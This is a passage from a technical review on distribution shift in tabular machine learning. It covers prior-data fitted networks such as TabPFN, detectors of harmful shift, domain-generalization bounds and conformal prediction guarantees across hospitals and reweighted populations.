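1. Draw a random rule $\phi$ that links inputs to outcomes, such as a small neural network with random weights.
2. Generate cases that follow the rule. Some of them, with their outcomes, form the context. The others are the queries.
3. Feed the network the context and the inputs of the queries. It outputs a probability for each possible outcome.
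4. Compare these probabilities with the generated outcomes and adjust the network to lower the NLL.

This loss uses the outcomes of the test cases, unlike the published VIDS objective. The rule also changes from dataset to dataset, so a network that ignores the context will predict badly.

Suppose the generator contains only two rules. In half of the datasets every patient has a 20% risk of disease, and in the other half every patient has an 80% risk. A context holds two patients, both ill. This happens in 4% of the low-risk datasets and 64% of the high-risk ones, so 94% of the datasets with such a context are high-risk. In those datasets with two ill context patients, 76% of the query patients are ill, so the prediction with the lowest NLL is 76%, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

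The general argument, as Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, set it out, splits the expected loss of a network $q_\theta$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\bigr] = C + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D},x}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \,\|\, q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{D})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the context and $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ is the posterior predictive distribution with the generator as the prior. The constant $C$ does not depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only when $q_\theta$ equals $p$. A large enough network with enough training should therefore approach $p$.

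The training loss averages only over contexts and queries that the generator produces, so training does not determine the network's predictions for any others. Even within the generator's range, the predictions are only as good as its assumptions. In the earlier example with a flag for children, a network trained on datasets that draw $\beta_2$ from the narrow prior and one trained on datasets that draw it from the wide prior would give different predictions for the child, although each would be calibrated on its own synthetic datasets.

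If the generator draws inputs and rules independently, the exact posterior predictive distribution for a child does not depend on how often children appear among the queries. Simulating more shifts therefore leaves the training target unchanged. It gives more weight to errors on unusual inputs, so training pushes the network to approximate the target well on those inputs too.

### Random input variances

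An experiment from 2024 tested this directly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a transformer on linear regression problems with eight inputs. Each training sequence had its own weights and noise level and up to 100 cases. For each new case the network output a prediction $\hat y$ and an uncertainty $\hat\sigma$, with the loss

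$$\log \hat\sigma + \frac{(y - \hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}.$$

This is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared error. The uncertainty must therefore include both the noise and the error from having seen few cases.

In standard training, every input has a variance of 1. Earlier studies had found that networks trained this way do badly when the input distribution changes. The team therefore drew eight new variances from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2 for every training sequence, and tested the result on four other distributions:

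| Test distribution | Variances of the eight inputs |
|---|---|
| Large | 4 for every input |
| Decreasing | 8, 4, 2.7, 2, 1.6, 1.3, 1.1, 1 |
| Shrinking | 8, 2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Rotated | As in "decreasing", but along random directions, so that the inputs are correlated |

In all four tests, the network trained with random variances matched the exact Bayesian prediction and uncertainty more closely than the standard network did. The paper plots the errors as curves but gives no summary numbers.

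Random variances probably help by making extreme inputs more common in training. A value beyond ±4 occurs about once in 16,000 draws in standard training, once in 1,300 with random variances and once in 22 in the "large" test. All test inputs are still within the support of the training distribution, because a normal distribution can produce any real value.

The experiment is also easier than the clinic's problem. The labelled cases and queries within each sequence have the same input distribution, which shifts only between training and test sequences. It is as if the network moved to a children's hospital and received labelled records of children there, so it never had to predict children's outcomes from adults' records.

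Further experiments, with standard inputs, showed where such networks fail. When the noise was four times its usual level, a network trained on 4,096 regression problems still gave roughly its usual uncertainty estimates. Training on 65,536 problems brought the estimates closer to the right level, but they were still too low. The exact Bayesian predictor started from the same wrong assumption about the noise but corrected it as cases accumulated. Training for too long also reduced accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of weights and noise. Accuracy in identifying the noise range for these combinations rose to 80% and then declined steadily, while accuracy on familiar combinations stayed the same. Networks trained on contexts of at least 45 cases did worse on contexts of fewer than 20.

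### Causal models that change over time

TabPFN is a PFN for tables. Its generator draws a random causal model, in which each quantity depends on others through random weights, plus some noise. It then picks some quantities as features and another as the label. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) add a second random causal model that takes time as input and changes some of the weights in the first. The context comes from earlier periods and the queries from later ones, so the network learns to continue a trend. They trained the network on about 31 million synthetic datasets.

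These shifts include more than covariate shift. Changing a weight among the causes of the features can alter $p(x)$ alone, but changing one between the features and the label alters $p(y \mid x)$, and both can happen in the same dataset.

Helli and colleagues tested the network on eight synthetic and ten real datasets, each split at a point in time. The competitors included ordinary TabPFN and several methods based on decision trees. The table gives the results on the later periods, with the best competitor for each measure:

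| Measure | Synthetic: best competitor | Synthetic: Drift-Resilient | Real: best competitor | Real: Drift-Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| ECE | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

Across all 18 datasets, accuracy rose from 0.688 to 0.744. On the real datasets, the AUC hardly changed, so the network ranked cases no better than its best competitor, but calibration error fell by a quarter. On unshifted data from the real datasets, the new version was slightly less accurate than ordinary TabPFN (0.814 against 0.822). The averages for shifted data mix all kinds of shift, so they do not isolate the gain under covariate shift.

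The gain did not carry over to a later and very different collection of 14 datasets. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues report that Drift-Resilient TabPFN lowered accuracy on shifted data by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points where the shift was harmful. Results were measurably worse on three image datasets, which the network received as lists of features from a vision model. Their shifts, such as from photographs to drawings, have little in common with the gradual trends over time that the generator imitates.

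### How close the networks come to the exact answer

Training is imperfect, so a PFN may differ from the posterior predictive distribution of its own generator. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*. They took realistic features from the generator of TabICL, another PFN for tables, and produced the labels with small random neural networks. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, can approximate the exact posterior predictive distribution for this generator, one dataset at a time. Its NLL was slightly lower than the PFN's, and the gap was largest for context sizes that were rare in pretraining.

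The generators behind the best current networks are too complicated for such a check. The team therefore trained several networks independently, with the same settings but different synthetic data, and measured how often two of them predicted different classes on real datasets. For a small version of TabICL, this disagreement rate fell quickly as the number of pretraining datasets grew to about 10,000. Adding much more data after that lowered it only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Making the network six times larger lowered it from 7.5% to 5.9%. Averaging the predictions of four to eight networks improved the log score by 1.7% to 3.1%, so part of the error differs between networks. This method cannot detect errors that all the networks share.

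Hülskamp and colleagues think the disputed cases are mostly ones that the generator rarely produces. Shifted queries are often such cases, especially because the standard TabPFN and TabICL generators draw the context and the queries from the same process. Such a generator may be able to produce a query about an infant with a context of adult records, but too rarely for the network to learn much about it.

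They also divide the datasets that a PFN is applied to into those the generator could have produced, perhaps in other proportions, and those to which it assigns zero probability. For the second group, there is no exact answer to compare with, and the network may do well or badly. The same limit of support applies to subsamples, but there it concerns single patients rather than whole datasets.

### The quality of TabPFN's intervals

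A PFN that approximates its prior well can still have a poor prior. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes on six mathematical functions and two real datasets, without a deliberate shift. They scored each 95% interval by its width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which it missed the outcome. Lower scores are better. Some of the results, as medians over 20 runs and with low noise for the functions, were:

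| Problem | Inputs | Training cases | Gaussian process | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank function | 40 | 1,600 | 0.047 | 0.970 |
| Rosenbrock function | 10 | 400 | 1.588 | 0.500 |
| Buckling function | 4 | 40 | 1.567 | 0.656 |
| Elevators (real) | 18 | 720 | 1.685 | 1.327 |
| Pumadyn (real) | 32 | 1,280 | 0.950 | 1.137 |

Neither the Gaussian process nor TabPFN won consistently. On the Griewank function, the Gaussian process had a kernel that suited the problem and scored 20 times better than TabPFN. On the Rosenbrock function, its default kernel was a poor choice, and a different one improved the results considerably. On the buckling problem, penalties for misses made up 97% of the Gaussian process's score, so its intervals were far too narrow. TabPFN's intervals incurred almost no penalty there and were probably wider than necessary.

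### When the context changes the answer

The prediction also depends on which records are in the context. Shi and colleagues drew 20 contexts of 100 protein mutations each from a pool of 8,754, and used TabPFN 2.6 with each one to estimate how the same mutation affects the protein's stability. Six estimates were positive and 14 negative. They also estimated the effect of a job-training programme on earnings from before the programme. The true effect must be zero, but the estimates ranged from −676 to 952 dollars.

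Resampling the context gave inaccurate estimates of this variation. In a simulation with 300 cases, the ordinary bootstrap overestimated the variance by 64%, and subsamples of 30 cases, after the usual correction for their size, underestimated it by 55%. The bootstrap repeats some records, and a PFN may respond to repeated records differently from new ones.

Shi and colleagues therefore leave the inputs alone and alter the outcomes. They compute the difference between each outcome and its prediction. For each new run of the network, they reverse the sign of about half of these differences, chosen at random. The spread of the new estimates gives a standard error. To allow for systematic error, they also widen the interval on each side by the largest change that any run produced.

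Systematic error is worst at the edge of the data, where covariate shift tends to move inputs. In one simulation, the true relation was $y = x^2$ plus noise, and the 300 inputs came from a standard normal distribution, so only about two exceeded 2.5. At $x = 3$, the average estimate was off by 1.25, and nominal 95% intervals based on the standard error alone contained the true mean in 68% of repetitions. The extra margin raised coverage to 94%.

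On seven real prediction tasks with contexts of 1,000 records, the margin raised average coverage from 61–84% to 97–100%. The intervals were 1.6 to 2.3 times as wide as those of a benchmark that used the bias and variance measured over many contexts. The true means are unknown for real data, so a model fitted to a much larger sample took their place. Errors in that model would make the coverage figures wrong too.

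### Warning of a harmful shift

Since standard PFNs are poorly prepared for shifted queries, Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD, a method for detecting harmful shifts. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict some labelled, ordinary records correctly while contradicting the network's original predictions on a new unlabelled batch. On an ordinary batch, these goals conflict, so the loss on the labelled records stays high. On a harmfully shifted batch, the original predictions tend to be uncertain and easy to change, so the loss falls further. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs with ordinary batches.

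The team tested it on 14 datasets with batches of 128 cases. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The harmful shifts ranged from 7.4 points to 83.5, the latter for a dataset on forest cover. Averaging the reported rates over the seven datasets in each group gives:

| Method | Alarm after a harmful shift | No alarm after a benign shift |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
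| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Entropy of the predictions | 96% | 42% |

The last row is encouraging for PFNs because entropy measures the network's own uncertainty. That uncertainty evidently changes in most cases where a shift does harm, even though the network was not trained for it. But it also changes when a shift does no harm. Monitoring entropy raised an alarm in every test on a census dataset where accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the shifted data. CALD raised no alarm there, but it gave a false alarm at least 98% of the time on a dataset of bank customers. The alarm rates also do not show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

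CALD's figures are also somewhat favourable because the team chose its learning rate for each dataset using batches known to be shifted. They report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

### Generated datasets or subsamples

A synthetic data generator can put infants among the queries when the context contains only adults, which no subsample of adult records can do. It can also produce a severe shift every time, whereas random samples rarely contain one. It uses a known rule to generate the outcome for each new input, so it avoids the mistake of changing a heart rate while keeping the old diagnosis.

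However, the outcomes are correct only in the generated world. Subsamples consist of real patients, so they contain real links between height, weight and disease, whereas the designer of a generator has to build in such links or hope that random causal models will include something similar. The checks on simulated shifts described earlier apply here too, but a designer who has no records of infants can't compare the generated infants with real ones.

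A clean test would be to train two PFNs on the same rules, one with contexts and queries from the same input distribution and the other with contexts and queries from different distributions. Comparing their calibration on real datasets where only $p(x)$ changes would measure what the simulated shifts contribute. None of these studies made that comparison. Liu, Cai and colleagues shifted context and queries together, and Helli and colleagues mixed covariate shift with changes in $p(y \mid x)$.

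## Guarantees for shifts that were never simulated

A model that does well on many simulated shifts can still fail on a real one. Mathematical guarantees can cover unseen shifts, but each needs an assumption that links the new population to the available data. The assumption may be that the new population comes from the same source as the training environments, that it reweights existing records by known amounts, or that it reweights them by unknown amounts that belong to a stated class.

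### More environments or larger ones

Suppose a developer has records from $n$ patients at each of $K$ hospitals and wants to use the model in another hospital. The usual assumption is that all the hospitals, including the new one, are independent draws from one distribution over hospitals. The hospitals may differ in $p(y \mid x)$ as well as in $p(x)$.

A short calculation shows why $K$ and $n$ cannot replace each other. Let the model's accuracy average 80% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them. If the developer estimates this average from the $K$ hospitals, the standard error is

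$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{K} + \frac{0.15}{K n}}.$$

The term with $0.10^2$ comes from differences between hospitals, and the other from chance among the patients within them.

| Hospitals | Patients in each | Patients in all | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

A hundred times as many patients from the same ten hospitals gain almost nothing.

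The same pattern appears in a bound by Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. Their predictor receives a patient's measurements together with the unlabelled measurements of everyone else in that hospital. For a common type of kernel, the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss in a new environment is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

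$$A\sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{K}} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{K}}.$$

The constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the loss and on how flexible the predictor is. The term with $n$ arises because each hospital's input distribution is known only from a sample. It vanishes as the samples grow, but the other two terms shrink only as $K$ increases.

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gives separate minimums for the two numbers. To keep the gap below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

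$$K \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{8\,\mathcal{C}}{\delta}$$

environments, where $\mathcal{C}$ measures how many substantially different options the learner can choose from. The size of the environments does not appear in this condition. The minimum size, on the other hand, can fall as $K$ grows, though never below $64/\varepsilon^2$. Baxter's learner also has an advantage that a clinic may lack, because it chooses a set of candidate models and then uses labelled records from the new environment to pick one.

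The constants are far too pessimistic to use for planning. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the condition requires about 130,000 environments even when $\mathcal{C} = 1$. If the developer only wants to check one finished model, and each environment is large enough to measure the model's loss accurately, 150 environments are enough by Hoeffding's inequality.

### Good averages and bad hospitals

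These bounds apply to the average loss over environments, and the loss at a particular hospital can be much higher. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.1, up to a fifth of hospitals could have a loss of 0.5.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, directly limit the share of bad environments. Their method uses the worst-case objective described earlier and picks the model with the smallest maximum error across the $K$ known environments.

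Suppose some available model keeps its error below a limit $\tau$ in every environment, with a margin to spare. Then the share of new environments where the chosen model exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order

$$\frac{d \ln^2 K + \ln(1/\delta)}{K}.$$

Here $d$ is the largest number of environments that the available models can split in every possible way, with errors clearly below $\tau$ in one part and above $\tau$ in the other. Dwork and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general. The share of bad environments therefore falls roughly as $1/K$. In the simplest case, where a model fixed in advance does well in each of 30 randomly drawn hospitals, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in ten hospitals.

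Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, reach a more discouraging result. They study models that output a set of possible labels, such as several diagnoses, and require that in each environment the set rarely omits the true label, whichever label that is. If environments can differ in any way at all, then for linear models with two or more inputs, no number of known environments guarantees that good results carry over to new ones. A guarantee becomes possible if the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution whose covariance has the same shape in every environment and differs only in scale. The number of environments needed then grows with the number of inputs and with the square of the number of labels.

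This does not contradict Dwork and colleagues, whose limit on $d$ grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero. Tsibulsky and colleagues allow no margin, so an environment counts as a failure as soon as the miss rate reaches the threshold.

### Why 95% coverage takes about 20 hospitals

Conformal prediction turns a model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure. The developer sets aside $m$ labelled records, measures the model's error on each, and takes the $r$-th smallest error as the half-width of every interval, with

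$$r = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil.$$

The only assumption the guarantee makes about the model or the data is that the records and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $m+1$, so it is no larger than the $r$-th smallest error with probability at least $r/(m+1) \ge 1-\alpha$.

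With 19 records and a 95% target, $r$ is 19, and the largest observed error works because $19/20 = 0.95$. With 18 records, even the largest error guarantees only $18/19 = 0.947$, so the interval has to include every possible value. In general, a finite interval requires

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

Patients from one hospital tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 patients from ten hospitals are not exchangeable with a patient from an eleventh. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, solve this by drawing one patient at random from each hospital. These patients are exchangeable with a patient from a new hospital, and the number of hospitals $K$ takes the place of $m$:

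| Target coverage | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals needed | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 |

Dunn and colleagues use a version that refits the model for each candidate outcome, which needs one hospital more than the table shows.

Using one patient per hospital wastes data and makes the interval depend on which patients are drawn. In a simulation with 100 groups of 100 cases, the upper end of a 90% interval ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 across draws. Averaging the results of 100 draws narrowed this range to between 2.4 and 2.7. Averaging lowers the proven coverage from 90% to 80%, although the coverage observed in simulations stayed close to 90%.

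Intervals with 95% coverage can also fail often for one group. If they miss the outcome half the time for a tenth of the patients and never for the others, the average miss rate is still 5%. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, show how to control this when the data contain independent repeated measurements. They limit the average squared miss rate to $\alpha^2$, which is 0.0025 for a 95% target, compared with 0.025 in the example. The limit makes the intervals wider, but only slightly when the model fits well.

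A hospital may want a guarantee about its own patients rather than about one patient from a random hospital. In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) construct intervals that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, cover a share $1-\alpha$ of the cases in a new environment, such as this hospital. For each calibration environment, they find the half-width needed to cover that share of its cases, then take a high quantile of these half-widths. This requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ calibration environments, however many records each one holds.

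One of their experiments shows how severe this limit can be. The team predicted dopamine concentrations between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar from the current in an electrode. They used five electrodes for fitting and calibration, with about 20,000 readings each, and treated each electrode as an environment. With $\delta$ below 0.33, the method returned the full range. They had split the electrodes in half, which leaves two or three for calibration, and with two the method can't return a narrower range unless $\delta$ is at least 1/3.

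Leaving out one electrode at a time, so that all five serve both purposes, gave narrower intervals. The simple split did better in an animal recognition task with 50 camera traps. In both tasks, one unusual environment could widen the intervals for all the others. If a few labelled cases from the new environment are available, Duchi and colleagues use them to rescale the intervals.

### When the new mix is known

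The guarantees above need many real environments. A single clinic can do without them if only $p(x)$ changes and the developer knows how. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration record the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

The half-width $t$ is then the smallest error size for which

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i \le t} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl[\sum_{i} w(x_i) + w(x^*)\Bigr],$$

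where $s_i$ is the model's error on record $i$ and $x^*$ is the new patient. If all weights are 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction. Otherwise, the condition for a finite interval becomes

$$\sum_i w(x_i) \ge w(x^*)\Bigl(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Bigr).$$

Because the weights average about 1 in the training population, the left side is close to the number of records. If the share of small patients rises from 10% to 90%, a small patient has a weight of 9, and a 95% interval requires about $9 \times 19 = 171$ records instead of 19. Weights for gradual shifts can be much larger. When tilting moves the mean heart rate from 75 to 95, with a standard deviation of 10, the interval requires about 140 records for a patient with a heart rate of 95 and about 7,700 for a patient at 115.

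Developers often have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to distinguish the clinic's inputs from unlabelled inputs of the new population. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and gives an input $x$ probability $c(x)$ of coming from the new population, the weight is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$.

To see the effect of a wrong weight, suppose the model's errors in blood pressure follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for average-sized patients and 10 for small ones. The target is 90%, and small patients make up 90% of the new ward. With plenty of calibration records, the results are:

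| Share of small patients assumed | Half-width (mmHg) | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no weighting) | 9.0 | 66% |
| 50% | 13.1 | 83% |
| 90% (correct) | 15.9 | 90% |

Even the half-corrected weights recover most of the lost coverage. In the worst case, coverage falls by half the distance $\lVert p_{\text{assumed}} - p_{\text{use}} \rVert_1$. For the middle row, this drop is 40 points, so the guaranteed coverage is only 50%, far below the actual 83%.

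If the ward contains infants and the clinic has no records of them, the weight for an infant is infinite. A developer who knows this can give infants an interval that includes every value, which is valid but uninformative. If the weights are instead estimated with a classifier that relies mostly on heart rate, an infant may get a moderate weight and therefore a narrow interval, which hides the problem. If infants make up 30% of the ward and none of their intervals contains the true value, coverage in the ward is 63% even though it is 90% for everyone else.

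### Every reweighting in a class

A developer who doesn't know the new mix can ask for a guarantee that holds for many mixes at once. For separate groups this is straightforward. If group $g$ has coverage $c_g$ and makes up a share $q_g$ of the new population, the overall coverage is

$$\sum_g q_g\, c_g.$$

If every $c_g$ is at least 95%, this sum is also at least 95% for any shares. Calibrating each group separately therefore protects against every mix of the groups, and none of the mixes has to be simulated.

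The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration records, at least 19 for a finite 95% interval. That is easy with two groups, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups. With 5,000 records, each group would have about five on average, so most of the intervals would be infinite.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès reduce this price by restricting the class. Their method lets the half-width depend on $d$ chosen features of the input and guarantees coverage under every non-negative weight that is a linear combination of those features. The features can be overlapping groups, such as small patients and patients over 60. Under suitable conditions, the coverage exceeds the target by at most about

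$$\frac{d}{m+1} \times \frac{\text{largest weight}}{\text{average weight}}.$$

With ten characteristics and a constant, $d$ is 11. If there are 5,000 records and the population shifts to consist entirely of a group that now makes up 40% of it, the excess is at most about half a percentage point.

Coverage can still fall short for shifts outside the smaller class, however. Suppose two characteristics are independent and each is present in half of the patients. Suppose also that the intervals cover 100% of patients with exactly one characteristic and 80% of patients with both or neither. Average coverage is then 90% among patients with the first characteristic, and also among patients with the second. But in a ward where all patients have both, coverage is 80%. The weight for that ward is a product of the two characteristics, so it is not in the class.

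Multicalibration applies the same idea to probabilities. Under covariate shift, the average error of a predicted probability $f(x)$ in the new population is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[y - f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[w(x)\,(y - f(x))\bigr].$$

The right side contains only training data and the weight. If it is close to zero for every weight in a class, the average prediction is nearly right in every population those weights can produce. Multicalibration requires this separately at each confidence level, so errors at different levels cannot cancel. Kim and colleagues used it in 2022 to protect estimates against unknown shifts. Dwork and colleagues note that Kim's result assumes the weights are bounded and come from a restricted family.

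Among the adults with a confidence of 0.90 in the opening example, a model multicalibrated for build would give 0.94 to the average-sized ones and 0.75 to the small ones. The 0.75 would also be right for the children at 0.90, who are all small.

However, the figure for small adults comes from 12 records and has a standard error of 12.5 points. Reducing that error to 2.5 points takes 300 records for that group at that confidence level, and doing the same for 1,024 groups would take over 300,000 records.

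### What simulated environments can claim

Random subsamples of one clinic's records are exchangeable with each other, so the grouped guarantees apply to the next subsample from that clinic, but not to a children's ward, which is not another such subsample. Drawing more subsamples can make the $1/\sqrt{K}$ terms arbitrarily small, but those terms measure only the uncertainty about the model's average loss on such subsamples.

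For a guarantee about real hospitals, the clinic counts as one environment. With $K = 1$, the target can be at most 50%, as the table of hospitals shows, however many subsamples the developer draws. With records from 20 hospitals, $K$ is 20, even if the developer takes 50 subsamples from each. Generated datasets have the same limitation, because a guarantee based on them extends to a real dataset only if real datasets arise in the same way as the generated ones. The prior of a pretrained network relies on the same assumption.

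The simulation does not have to match reality exactly for a guarantee to hold. Suppose that no kind of environment is more than $c$ times as common in reality as in the simulation. If the model fails in a fraction $\gamma$ of simulated environments, it fails in at most a fraction $c\gamma$ of real ones. With $c = 5$ and a failure rate of 1% in the simulation, the real failure rate is at most 5%.

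Random subsampling makes $c$ very large for severe shifts. If all real shifts were like the earlier example, where the share of small patients rose from 10% to 90%, $c$ would be at least 2.7 million for samples of ten, and no realistic test could establish a failure rate low enough to compensate. If a developer instead draws the share of small patients uniformly between 0% and 100%, a fifth of the simulated environments have a share above 80%. If the real wards are spread evenly between 80% and 100%, $c$ is then 5.

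This argument needs an estimate of $c$, which the simulation cannot provide. For simple reweightings, a guarantee for each group makes this estimate unnecessary. The developer can still train on simulated mixes and then calibrate each group on held-out real records, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how realistic the simulation was.

### Synthetic data with a few real records

A new clinic for infants might soon have 15 labelled cases, too few for an ordinary 95% interval. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) supplements such a small calibration set with a large synthetic one. The method compares the model's errors on the two sets and uses the synthetic errors to choose the interval's width, within limits set by the real errors.

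With 15 real records, a 95% target and a large synthetic set, the interval's half-width under one setting of the method is either the largest error on the real records or the 95% quantile of the errors on the synthetic ones, whichever is larger. By the ranking argument, the largest real error alone guarantees a coverage of $15/16$, or 93.75%. Bad synthetic data can make the interval too wide but cannot lower this guarantee. If the synthetic errors resemble the real ones, the interval is finite and close to the right width, whereas ordinary conformal prediction would have to include every value.

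Bashari and colleagues prove such a lower limit for any synthetic data, even if the developer selects synthetic cases because they resemble the real ones. Mixing real and synthetic data would not give this protection. In experiments with ImageNet photographs and images generated by Stable Diffusion and FLUX, the method gave more informative prediction sets than ordinary conformal prediction, in some cases with as few as 15 real calibration images.

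The guarantee still requires the real calibration records to be exchangeable with the new case. Records from 15 infants can support intervals for other infants from the same population, but records from 15 adults cannot, no matter how many synthetic infants the developer adds.
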